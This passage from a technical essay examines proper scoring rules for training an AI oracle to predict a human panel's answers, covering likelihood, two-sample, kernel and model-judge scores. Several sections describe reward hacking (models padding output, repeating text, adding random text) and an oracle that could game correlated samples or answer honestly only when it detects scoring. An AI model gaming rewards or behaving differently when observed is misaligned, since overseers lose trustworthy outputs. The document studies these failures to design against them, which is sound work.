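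For the bridge, the operators could ask both the oracle and the panel, "What single type of damage closed the bridge? Answer in one to three words." "Physical damage" would then be unacceptable, and the operators could give the oracle zero reward for any answer at the wrong level of detail. The oracle would get at least that much for writing nonsense with zero confidence, so it gains nothing by being vague. If a panel member answers at the wrong level, the operators can set the reward for that episode to zero, whatever the oracle wrote.

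Like a list of options, a more detailed question can give too much away. Asking what type of damage closed the bridge reveals that it was damaged. The risk is greater when the question's writer already knows the answer. In Chandak and colleagues' project, more than 40% of the questions selected from news articles contained the answer, although the model had been instructed to avoid this. A model trained on questions with these leaks left in got worse at forecasting. Operators can reduce the risk by having someone who doesn't know the answer write the question, and by letting people reply that no type of damage they can think of was the cause.

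## Likelihood and repeated sampling

An oracle built on a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, so it doesn't need to state its confidence. The model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On the bridge question, it might write "flood damage" on 35% of attempts and "rust" on 18%, without stating either percentage.

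Operators can score these proportions directly by looking up the probability the model assigns to the human answer, or by having the oracle answer twice and comparing both samples with the human answer.

### The probability of the human's text

Suppose the human answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The scorer feeds them to the model in order and records the probability that the model gives to each next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, so the logarithm is a sum:

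ln p(y) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

This is the logarithmic score with every possible text counted as a possible answer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different texts of ten tokens. The Brier and spherical scores would require the probabilities of all of them, while the logarithmic score requires only the probability of the observed text. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score in wide use for training text generators.

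Write q(y) for the share of people who would write exactly the text y. The average score is

Σ_y q(y) ln p(y) = Σ_y q(y) ln q(y) − Σ_y q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)].

The oracle can't change the first sum. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p equals q for every text and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. Developers already train language models to raise this score on human-written text, which fits Wei Dai's description of a counterfactual oracle as supervised learning.

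### Wording and length

People can give the same answer in many different words, and this score also rewards the oracle for predicting the words. If c is the cause that a text y names (counting "don't know" as a cause), then

ln p(y) = ln p(c) + ln p(y | c).

The first term depends on how well the oracle predicts the cause, and the second on how well it predicts the wording. On the bridge question, with "corrosion" and "rust" counted together, a perfect oracle averages −1.08 on the first term. The second term has no comparable fixed value, because it keeps falling as answers get longer.

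In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers to general instructions. Their best models had an average log-likelihood of about −0.9 per token on new answers. At that rate, a 100-token explanation of the closure would score about −90, and the cause would account for roughly 1% of that. Suppose an oracle gives corrosion 10% instead of 40% and flood damage 65% instead of 35%. This serious mistake lowers its score by 0.34 points on average, which it could make up by predicting the wording 0.4% better.

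Honest reporting is still optimal, but a real oracle has limited training. It may learn how people phrase their explanations long before it learns which explanations they give. Differences in length also add noise, since a 200-token answer would score about −180 and a 20-token answer about −18.

Dividing each score by the length of the human answer makes the score improper, because it acts as a bonus for short answers. If half the panel writes 10 tokens and the other half writes 50, the oracle does best by giving the short answers a total probability of 83%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried this division and found little difference in performance, but they didn't measure whether long and short answers kept their true shares.

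To find which tokens in a reference answer carry the useful information, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, had a model reason about a question several times and recorded how each token's probability changed. Typically, the reasoning affected the probabilities of only 2–3% of the tokens, and in some collections fewer than 1%. In one example, where the model had to revise a paragraph after reading reviewers' comments, adding up the log probabilities gave a higher score to an attempt that gave up than to one that made nearly all the right changes.

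The remedy gives more weight to the tokens whose probabilities vary most between attempts. Models trained this way learned faster. However, the reward uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms, and its weights depend on the model's own attempts, so honest probabilities are no longer guaranteed to score best. For an oracle, asking people for short answers in a fixed format seems safer, because it leaves less wording to predict.

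### Likelihood as a training reward

Since 2025, several groups have used the likelihood of a reference answer to train models to reason. The model writes its reasoning, a program adds the reference answer, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer given the reasoning. This method doesn't need a program that checks answers.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) uses the probability the model gives the reference answer, rather than its logarithm. The paper proves that this probability equals the average exact-match score. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 35%, a sampled answer will match it 35% of the time. Using the probability directly removes the noise from sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the paper's smallest model scored 46.9%, and a model trained with a separate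 answer-checking model scored 47.0%.

The plain probability has the same fault as exact match, because the oracle scores highest by assigning all its probability to "flood damage". That matters little when each question has one right answer, but with a panel it hides the panelists' disagreement.

A single unlikely word can also dominate the reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If a better synonym raises the first to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by dropping reference answers longer than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues instead averaged the token probabilities, so the same change raises the reward only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they used the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average, accuracy on a set of science and maths problems fell from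 55.4% to 33.5%.

But the average isn't a proper score either. It is linear in each probability, so among answers of equal length the oracle scores best by putting all its probability on the most common next token.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards directly. The table shows results for a small Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Perplexity falls as the model gives the reference answers more probability, and would be 1 if the model predicted every token in those answers with certainty.

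| Reward | Correct, taking the likeliest token each time | Correct, sampling at random | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

The model trained on log probability did about as well as the others when it took the most likely token each time. It did worse when it sampled because it left some probability on other plausible answers. That is a drawback in a maths test, but an oracle that predicts a panel's answers should spread its probability this way.

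Long answers gave very different results. At an average log probability of −0.9 per token, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, which is too small to teach the model anything. On written proofs, the probability reward left perplexity unchanged at 3.62. The log probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but ordinary supervised training without reasoning did equally well. The model's reasoning had also shrunk from 474 tokens to 9. When the researchers forced it to keep reasoning, its predictions got worse. They don't fully know why, although shorter reasoning already correlated with higher log probabilities in the original model.

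Long reasoning causes a different problem, because it makes the reward worse at distinguishing better reasoning from worse. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that as reasoning gets longer, the reference answer ends up with a similar probability whether the reasoning leads to a right or a wrong answer. They trained less often on questions the model was very unsure about, and penalized long reasoning when all attempts at a question received similar rewards. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 56.2% to 58.0%, although accuracy on one test fell by 2.7 percentage points.

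All these rewards measure the probability of text that somebody else wrote. Rewarding a model for the probability of its own text is much easier to exploit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested such a bonus, and the model learned to write long, repetitive responses. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that ungrammatical word lists and repeating loops matched or beat trained text generators on a standard likelihood measure. An oracle can't raise its score this way when the scorer measures the probability of the human answer, because the oracle doesn't control that text.

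### Two samples and one human answer

Some text generators can produce samples but can't report the probability of a given text. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a way to evaluate such a model. Their method takes two independent samples, x₁ and x₂, and compares them with the human text y:

S = 1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂].

Each bracket counts as 1 if the two texts are the same and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore gains a point if at least one sample matches the human answer, and loses a point if it gives the same wrong answer twice. On the bridge question, this works out as follows:

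| Outcome | Score | Sampling at the true shares | Always "flood damage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sample matches | 1 | 46% | 35% |
| No match, two different answers | 0 | 35% | 0% |
| No match, same answer twice | −1 | 19% | 65% |
| **Average score** | | **0.266** | **−0.30** |

These are the same averages as under the Brier score, and the proof is short. Hold the human answer y fixed. Each sample equals y with probability p(y), so the first two terms average 2p(y). Both samples equal a particular text x with probability p(x)², so the last term averages Σ_x p(x)². Together they give

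2p(y) − Σ_x p(x)²,

which is the Brier score. The oracle therefore does best by writing each answer as often as people do, although the scorer never sees a probability.

Without the last term, the scorer would only count matches. An oracle that samples at the true shares would score 0.27 points per sample, and one that always writes "flood damage" would score 0.35. Because "flood damage" scores above average, training would make the oracle write it more often. This would raise the average and make every other answer worse relative to it, until the oracle wrote only "flood damage".

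In training, the scorer can give each sample one point for matching the human answer and subtract the share of the oracle's other samples that are identical to it. If q_k is the share of people who give answer k and p_k is how often the oracle gives it, that answer scores q_k − p_k on average. If 35% of people answer "flood damage" and the oracle writes it 60% of the time, it scores −0.25 on average, so training makes it less common. If 18% of people answer "rust" and the oracle writes it 5% of the time, it scores 0.13 on average and becomes more common. When the oracle gives each answer as often as people do, every answer scores zero on average, and training stops changing how often the oracle gives it.

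Two samples are enough to make honesty optimal, and taking more only reduces the noise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the same point about a related method, whose properness doesn't depend on the number of samples or the variance of an unbiased estimate.

With more samples, the last term should average over pairs of different samples. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) does this for a score that uses distances instead of exact matches. Comparing each sample with itself as well adds matches that always occur. With two samples, this mistake halves the penalty for repetition, so the best strategy on the bridge question becomes writing "flood damage" 45% of the time.

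### Longer texts

Two people almost never write the same long text, and two long samples from an oracle almost never match, so the two-sample score would be zero in nearly every episode. If a program can sort answers into non-overlapping groups, the scorer can compare groups instead of exact texts, and the proof still holds. Otherwise, the scorer can divide the text into smaller pieces.

Shao and colleagues (2024) scored each token separately. Given the human text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in a fixed list, which makes the Brier and spherical scores practical. If all of these predictions are right, the probability of the whole text is also right.

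They trained models this way on translation and summarization. When they trained from scratch, the logarithmic score gave the fastest progress and the best results, and the Brier score did worst. But switching to the Brier score for the final stage of training often helped. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the English-to-German translation score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 25.4 to 29.2. This doesn't show that the model's probabilities became more accurate. In a separate test with a smaller model, the logarithmic score got worse during this stage even as the translations improved. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) later extended squared scores to another kind of text generator.

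The model in the 2025 paper predicts a list of numbers that stands for several tokens at once, so it has no token probabilities to score. Its evaluation measure, BrierLM, applies the two-sample score to short runs of tokens. At each point in a human text, the model reads everything so far and produces two continuations. The program scores the first token, then the first two, three and four tokens, each time treating the run as a single answer. After averaging each of the four scores over the whole test set, it combines them:

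BrierLM = 100 × (B₁ × B₂ × B₃ × B₄)^(1/4).

Shao and colleagues compared BrierLM with the logarithmic loss on ordinary language models at different stages of training. The correlation was −0.966, so the two measures ranked the models almost identically. An ordinary model with 281 million parameters scored 6.05 on BrierLM, and one with 849 million scored 8.98. One of the new models scored 5.72 with 44% less training computation than the 281-million-parameter model.

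The formula is useful for audits but can't serve as the reward for a single episode, because each score is −1, 0 or 1 and multiplying four of them gives a meaningless result. Operators can add the four scores instead, since a sum of proper scores is also proper. But short runs of tokens bring back the problem of wording, because most of them reflect how a person writes and contain very little information about what closed the bridge.

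### Keeping the samples independent

The proof requires that neither sample depends on the other. If the oracle can tell which sample it is writing, perhaps because the software numbers its requests, it could write "flood damage" first and "don't know" second. The two would never match, so it would avoid the penalty and average 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 points, more than twice the honest score. The software should therefore send two identical requests with no shared memory and separate random numbers.

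A model that reasons before answering may settle on one cause each time it reasons. Suppose the oracle settles on flood damage 35% of the time, and on the other answers at their true shares. If it reasons separately for each sample, its average score is the full 0.266. But if the software generates the reasoning once and takes both samples from it, the samples will always be identical and the average falls to −0.47. Training would then push the oracle to stay undecided at the end of its reasoning. To score how often the oracle gives each answer overall, operators need to repeat the reasoning for every sample.

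The same issue makes likelihood harder to measure. The true probability of an answer is its average over every line of reasoning the model might follow. Averaging the log probabilities instead gives too low an estimate, because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore used 32 lines of reasoning per question for their more careful estimates, which raised the average log probability from −1.97 to −1.32 for the Llama model trained on the probability reward. The two-sample score doesn't have this bias because it only counts matches.

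Sampling also makes it easier to keep the oracle's answers sealed. The software can take both samples before the random draw decides whether the episode is scored. To calculate a likelihood, the software has to feed the human answer through the model, which it does only in scored episodes. BrierLM also feeds parts of the human text through the model. A capable oracle might recognise that this text isn't its own and predict honestly only when it is present. The prediction of the first token avoids this problem, because the model has read only the question at that point.

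Scoring by likelihood also requires access to the model's internal calculations. An oracle that reported its own probabilities could claim to have assigned a probability of 100% to any human answer, and nobody could add up the probabilities of 10⁴⁵ texts to check that they total 100%.

### From a distribution to one answer

Training on either score produces an oracle that answers like a randomly chosen member of the panel. When a user asks why the bridge closed, it will say "flood damage" 35% of the time and "rust" 18% of the time, with no sign that other answers were possible.

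Developers often make answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For answers one token long, an oracle that would give the answer "flood damage" 35% of the time would then give it 46% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would always give that answer. The score applies only to the settings used to take the samples or calculate the likelihood, so lowering the temperature afterwards undoes part of the training.

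A better option is to take 100 samples in an unscored episode and show the user how many gave each answer. The count for "flood damage" would usually be between about 25 and 45. This gives the user nearly the same information as a list of probabilities, and nobody has to write the list in advance.

However, more samples also give the oracle more chances to produce something harmful. Training on either score would do little to discourage rare answers that no person would write. If 1% of the oracle's answers are of this kind and it otherwise samples at the true shares, it loses on average about 0.01 points under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the two-sample score. With 100 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is such an answer.

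Operators could show only answers that appear in at least five of the 100 samples. If the harmful text is the same each time, this cuts the chance of a user seeing it to below 1%. But it would also usually hide a correct explanation that only one person in a hundred would give.

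## Graded similarity between texts

A program can't easily sort long explanations into groups that don't overlap. Scorers for longer answers therefore often measure how similar the oracle's answer is to the human one and give partial credit for a close match.

### Turning two texts into a number

The oldest of these scores count shared words. ROUGE, which came from research on summaries, counts the words or short runs of words that appear in both texts. Its precision is the shared fraction of the oracle's text, its recall is the shared fraction of the human's text, and the two combine into a single number called F1:

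F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

BLEU, which came from machine translation, calculates precision for runs of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean. If the oracle's text is shorter than the human's, BLEU multiplies the result by exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the oracle's text and r is the number in the human's, so that very short answers don't score well.

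Suppose a person writes "flood damage closed the bridge". The answer "flood damage never closed the bridge" means the opposite but gets a ROUGE F1 of 0.91 on single words. "High water wrecked it" gets zero. "Rust" also gets zero against "corrosion", while "structural damage" gets 0.5 against "flood damage". BLEU gives the answer with "never" a zero, but only because it shares no run of four words with the person's answer. Programs usually smooth zero counts to avoid this.

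Embedding scores are meant to compare texts by meaning. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a text. The network is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equals 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore uses a separate vector for each token and pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Averaging the similarities over the oracle's tokens gives precision, and averaging over the human's tokens gives recall. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses the resulting F1 as a reward for open-ended answers.

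Word overlap works better as a reward than these examples suggest. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several scores with people's choices between two chatbot replies. BLEU with five reference answers written by language models agreed with people 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BLEU, its average score on four instruction-following tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with the reward model. BLEU did poorly on maths, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

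These tests measure which reply people prefer, not whether a model reproduces the spread of answers that people would give. Similarity scores have a more basic fault as a measure of that spread.

### The vague answer in the middle

Suppose an embedding gives "corrosion" and "rust" a similarity of 0.95, and gives each a similarity of 0.3 with "flood damage". "Don't know" has a similarity of 0.05 with all three. "Structural damage", which nobody on the panel would write, has a similarity of 0.7 with each of the three causes and 0.1 with "don't know". Every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.

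If the reward is the similarity to the human answer, "corrosion" earns on average

0.22 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.51,

and "structural damage" earns

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55.

"Rust" also scores 0.51, "flood damage" 0.48 and "don't know" 0.29. The oracle therefore scores highest by giving an answer that no person would give, because that answer is closest on average to the answers people do give. A squared-error penalty has the same fault, since the best-scoring answer can be an average that nobody on the panel expects.

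With cosine similarity, an answer's average reward depends only on its own vector and the average of the panel members' vectors, each scaled to length 1. The best answer is the text whose vector points most nearly in the direction of that average. Choosing at random among several answers never helps, because the expected reward is then an average of their individual rewards.

Training on similarity scores can produce vague answers. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to match reference answers of about 185 words, using ROUGE or BERTScore as the reward. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, these models tended to give a generic definition of each one. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the share of answers that human raters scored at least 4 out of 5 rose only from about 38% to between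 41% and 42%. At half that size, training on BERTScore lowered the average rating from GPT-4 from 3.21 to 2.47. Li and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak because the rewards barely varied. That could be the whole explanation, but a generic answer is also a safer choice when a model is unsure what the reference contains.

Rescaling and cut-offs are both common adjustments, but only a cut-off can change which answer wins. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rescaled cosine similarity because almost any pair of explanations scored high. Applying the same straight-line formula to every similarity leaves the order of answers unchanged, so "structural damage" would still win. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) also set a cut-off τ, with similarities below it scoring zero and those above it scoring (similarity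 − τ)/(1 − τ). With a cut-off of 0.5, "corrosion" would earn 0.38 and "structural damage" 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.3, the vaguer "structural damage" would still win by 0.43 to 0.39, so the operators would have to know roughly what people will say before choosing the cut-off.

When there are several human answers, BLEU can give credit to a mixture of them that nobody wrote, because it counts a run of words as correct if it appears in any of the references. If one person writes "the flood damaged the eastern pier" and another writes "rust weakened the western pier", every word and every pair of adjacent words in "the flood damaged the western pier" appears in one of their answers. Scoring the oracle against each person separately and averaging the scores avoids this.

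### Correcting for similarity among the oracle's own answers

The repair is to subtract a term that grows when the oracle's answers resemble each other. Write k(x, y) for the similarity of texts x and y. If y is the human answer, and X and X′ are two independent samples from the oracle, the *kernel score* is

S = 𝔼 k(X, y) − ½ 𝔼 k(X, X′).

An oracle that always writes the same thing has a second term of ½, the largest possible here.

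| What the oracle writes | Average similarity to the human answer | Average similarity between its samples | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer at its true share | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Always "structural damage" | 0.55 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Always "corrosion" | 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Always "flood damage" | 0.48 | 1 | −0.02 |

To see why the true shares win, let p_i be how often the oracle gives answer i and q_i the share of people who give it, and let Y and Y′ be the answers of two random people. Averaged over the panel, the score equals

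½ 𝔼 k(Y, Y′) − ½ Σ_i Σ_j (p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) k(i, j).

The oracle can't change the first term. The double sum is zero when p = q, and for a suitable similarity function it is never negative, so the oracle can't score higher than it does when p = q. Statisticians call this sum the squared maximum mean discrepancy.

Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, point out that a kernel score needs only one human answer per question, whereas estimating the discrepancy needs more. If the kernel k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the kernel score is half the Brier score, and its two-sample version is half the two-sample score for exact matches.

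In training, each sample's reward can be its similarity to the human answer minus its average similarity to the oracle's other samples. Suppose the oracle almost always answers "structural damage". That answer gets 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 on average. An occasional "corrosion" gets 0.51 − 0.70 = −0.19, and an occasional "don't know" gets 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19. Both score higher than the vague "structural damage", so training makes them more common.

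The second term is useful by itself after training. Gruber and Buettner took several samples from a language model for each question and measured how similar they were to each other. On two sets of questions, this similarity was a better predictor of whether the model would answer correctly than the other uncertainty measures they tried. Operators could show readers the same figure, although for an oracle low similarity may only mean that people disagree.

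### What the similarity function must satisfy

The proof assumes that k is symmetric, meaning k(x, y) = k(y, x), but neither precision nor recall is symmetric on its own. Suppose half the panel writes "rust" and half writes "rust on the eastern pier", and k is the fraction of the second text's words that appear in the first. Then k is 1 when the longer answer comes first and 0.2 when the shorter one does. An oracle that matches the panel by giving each answer half the time gets a kernel score of 0.40, while one that always gives the longer answer gets 0.50.

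Models trained to maximize recall can learn to raise their scores by writing too much, at least when nothing corrects for it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many points. Switching to F1 helped at first, but later in training the model repeated identical critiques. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports that a model listed many emotion words to raise its chance of a match, so the researchers added a length penalty.

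The similarity must be **positive semidefinite**, meaning that the double sum is never negative, whatever numbers replace the differences p_i − q_i. This holds whenever the similarity is a dot product of vectors, one for each text, so cosine similarity from a fixed embedding satisfies the condition. A model trained to output a similarity for each pair of texts may violate it.

For example, suppose such a model rated "structural damage" at 0.9 with each of the three causes and left the other similarities unchanged. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of 26°, so "flood damage" and "corrosion" could be at most 52° apart, and their similarity would have to be at least 0.62. The model's figure is 0.3, so no set of vectors could produce these similarities. The kernel score then rewards dishonesty, since writing "structural damage" 75% of the time and "don't know" 25% of the time scores 0.27, while honest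 answers still score 0.22.

The F1 version of ROUGE for single words meets both conditions, because it equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts, which is always positive semidefinite. BERTScore's F1 is symmetric, but choosing the best match for each token can break the second condition. That condition fails, for instance, for three one-token texts whose vectors point east, north and north-east, plus a fourth text made of the first two tokens. (This example assumes that each token keeps the same vector in every text, whereas real token vectors change with context.) Operators can look for violations by computing the similarities among a few thousand varied answers and checking the resulting matrix for negative eigenvalues. Finding none doesn't prove that the condition holds for other texts.

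**Telling distributions apart.** Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, prove that a kernel score is proper for any similarity that meets the two conditions above. It is strictly proper only if different answer distributions always have different average vectors. (For some similarities these vectors have infinitely many entries.)

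If an embedding gives two meanings the same vector, the oracle can swap one for the other without lowering its score. Single-word ROUGE can't distinguish "the flood caused the corrosion" from "the corrosion caused the flood", because both contain the same words. If 40% of the panel wrote the first sentence and nobody wrote the second, an oracle could give the second 40% of the time and still get the best possible score.

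Cosine similarity has this weakness even when every text has its own vector. If each vector has 1,000 entries, any 1,002 texts allow at least two different distributions with the same average vector. A Gaussian similarity, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two vectors and σ sets the scale, removes this weakness. But as *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, this holds only in the space where the program evaluates the similarity. If the embedding gives two meanings the same vector, a Gaussian can't separate them.

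Strict properness also doesn't guarantee a large penalty. An oracle that writes "corrosion" every time it should write "rust" loses only 0.0016 points, which is welcome because the words mean the same thing here. An oracle that moves the same 18 percentage points from "flood damage" to "corrosion" loses 14 times as much. But if the embedding also rated "flood damage" and "corrosion" at 0.95, the penalty for that serious error would be just as small. Steinwart and Ziegel show that when there are infinitely many possible answers, even a strictly proper kernel score can barely separate some very different distributions.

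*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for a correct final answer to a maths problem and another for writing responses that differed from each other. The model gave the correct answer and then added random text. Multiplying the second reward by the response's similarity to the question didn't stop this, because the model added text that was superficially related to the question. A kernel score could be exploited in the same way if its two terms used different similarity functions, with the first comparing only final answers and the second comparing whole texts.

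### Training on kernel scores

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with a reward of this kind. For each piece of human text, the model writes several continuations. A frozen copy of the original model turns the continuations and the human text into vectors, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. A continuation's reward is its similarity to the human text minus its average similarity to the other continuations.

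In one experiment, a model with about a billion parameters learned translation from 100,000 sentence pairs. The table compares this reward with BLEU and with ordinary supervised training. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality. The last column is the average logarithmic loss per token on human translations, where lower is better.

| Training | COMET, one translation | COMET, best of 16 | Loss on human translations |
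|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.644 | 0.745 | 1.870 |
| Supervised | 0.717 | 0.795 | 1.782 |
| BLEU | 0.697 | 0.761 | 2.454 |
| Similarity with correction | 0.725 | 0.795 | 1.670 |

The model trained on BLEU translated better than the original model but became much worse at predicting what human translators write. Some of its translations started well and then drifted into lists of language names. Rewarding similarity without a correction would be expected to do this kind of damage, although BLEU also measures similarity differently from the corrected reward. Some runs with the corrected reward included an extra likelihood term, which may have lowered their loss. But in coding experiments, the corrected reward achieved lower loss than supervised training even without that term.

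Jelassi and colleagues also tried shrinking the correction. Without the likelihood term, halving or removing the correction made the loss on human text diverge, while the full correction lowered the loss steadily. They note that the shrunken version is no longer proper. On the bridge question, halving the correction would make it best to write "structural damage" 22% of the time and "don't know" only 12% of the time.

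Their main runs don't quite follow the proven formula either. They rescale the vectors using the model's own samples, so the similarity function changes as the model changes, and they normalise the result in the first term but not the second. Dropping the rescaling hurt performance more than most other changes they tried. Replacing the frozen model's weights with random ones hurt it only modestly, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a good representation of meaning. For an oracle, it would be safer to fix the similarity function before training and accept some loss of performance.

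The *energy score* uses distances in place of similarities. Shao and colleagues used it to train their continuous language model, which outputs vectors instead of tokens. Writing ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, the score is

S = 𝔼 ‖X − X′‖ − 2 𝔼 ‖X − y‖.

The first term rewards variety among the samples, and the second rewards closeness to the human text. The score is strictly proper for vectors, and stays so when every distance is raised to the same power between 0 and 2. At a power of exactly 2, it would compare only averages. A separate decoder recovers the original tokens from these vectors with over 99.9% accuracy, so different texts almost never share a vector. But preserving the exact tokens doesn't by itself place "corrosion" near "rust", and operators wanted graded similarity to capture that kind of closeness.

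Other projects use embedding similarity as one part of a larger reward, without a correction. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) rewarded a model for solving maths problems with short programs. Two of their three sets of rewards included similarity to a reference program, but the most accurate models were trained with the third. The sets also differed in other ways, so the similarity reward may not have caused the lower accuracy.

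### Scoring only some aspects of an answer

Operators usually care more about which cause an oracle names than about how it punctuates the answer. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicat (2016), argued that training AI systems to imitate every aspect of human behaviour wastes effort. She proposed two ways to score the aspects that matter.

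The first is *moment matching*, where moments are averages of chosen features of people's behaviour. If people answer a question with a number, the predictor can output the mean and variance of a bell curve. Training rewards it for giving the real answers high probability, and the system then imitates people by drawing numbers from the curve. In a more complex version, the predictor outputs goals that would explain a person's actions, and the system imitates the person by pursuing those goals with some random error.

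A kernel score can do something similar. If k is the dot product of two lists of features, the double sum in the proof is the squared distance between the oracle's average features and the panel's. Operators could include features for the cause and leave out features for style. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to current language models, training them so that one chosen attribute of their outputs follows a specified distribution. That method requires the target percentages in advance, but with a kernel score they can be learned from individual human answers.

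Taylor's second proposal is to add scores together. The sum of two proper scores is also proper, so the operators could add a score for the whole text to a score for selected features and give more weight to whichever matters more. If either score is strictly proper, the sum is too, so the weights affect only which errors an imperfect oracle corrects first.

Taylor was unsure whether selective scoring is safe. If an AI does part of a task differently from a person, that part might be dangerous. She hoped that a crude model of a person would at least not push the system towards extreme behaviour. In the bridge example, a crude model can produce answers no person would give. If half the panel expects the closure to last 2 weeks and half expects 10, the matching bell curve has a mean of 6 weeks and a standard deviation of 4, and about 7% of the closure lengths drawn from it would be negative.

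When an oracle answers in free text, chance or earlier training determines any feature that the score ignores. An oracle scored only on the cause it names gets the same score if it surrounds that cause with threats or false reassurance, and people would read those words in the unscored episodes. Adding a small amount of the logarithmic score for the whole text would penalise such additions, but the oracle would again have to learn how people phrase their answers.

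## A language model as judge of agreement

By word counts, "flood damage never closed the bridge" is a close match for its opposite. A language model given both sentences will usually detect the contradiction, and it will also identify "rust" and "corrosion" as meaning the same thing here. Operators can therefore use a language model as a *model judge* by asking it whether, or how far, two answers agree.

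### What the judge reads and returns

The judge receives the question, the human answer, the oracle's answer, and instructions on what counts as a match. It replies with "match" or "no match", or with a grade. Some programs instead use the probability that the judge assigns to "match", which lets the operators set their own threshold.

The judge's instructions set which variants of an answer count as a match, as a list of aliases does under exact match. For short factual questions, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) instructs the judge to accept equivalent names, spellings and dates, and to allow extra details that don't contradict the answer. The judge must also reject a reply that gives several possible answers without choosing one, which should stop an oracle from listing every possible cause of the closure.

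The judge should compare the two answers without working out its own. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) has its judge extract the final answer from a long response before comparing it with the reference, and forbids it to solve the problem itself. Suppose a judge's own answer to what causes the seasons is "the tilt of the Earth's axis", and it sometimes accepts that answer when the person wrote something else. If it did this more than 60% of the time, the oracle would score best by naming the tilt. That answer is correct, but the oracle would be predicting the judge's answer rather than the person's, and it would repeat the judge's mistakes on other questions.

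Graded scores are riskier than a yes-or-no verdict. The scale in *SAGE-QA* (2026) gives 0.80 to 0.94 to answers that overlap substantially but leave out or add something important. On the bridge question, 75% of people write "flood damage", "corrosion" or "rust". If "structural damage" scored 0.8 against each of these, it would average at least 0.60 and beat "corrosion", as it did under embedding similarity.

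*SAGE-QA* also compares the answer with each human reference separately and keeps the best grade. This makes sense when the references are all correct, but not when they come from a panel that disagrees. In a panel of ten, the chance that at least one person blames corrosion is 99.4%, and the chance that at least one blames flood damage is 98.7%. Keeping the best grade would therefore score the two answers almost the same, whereas averaging the ten verdicts would preserve the difference in how many people support each.

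### Why matching is easier than marking

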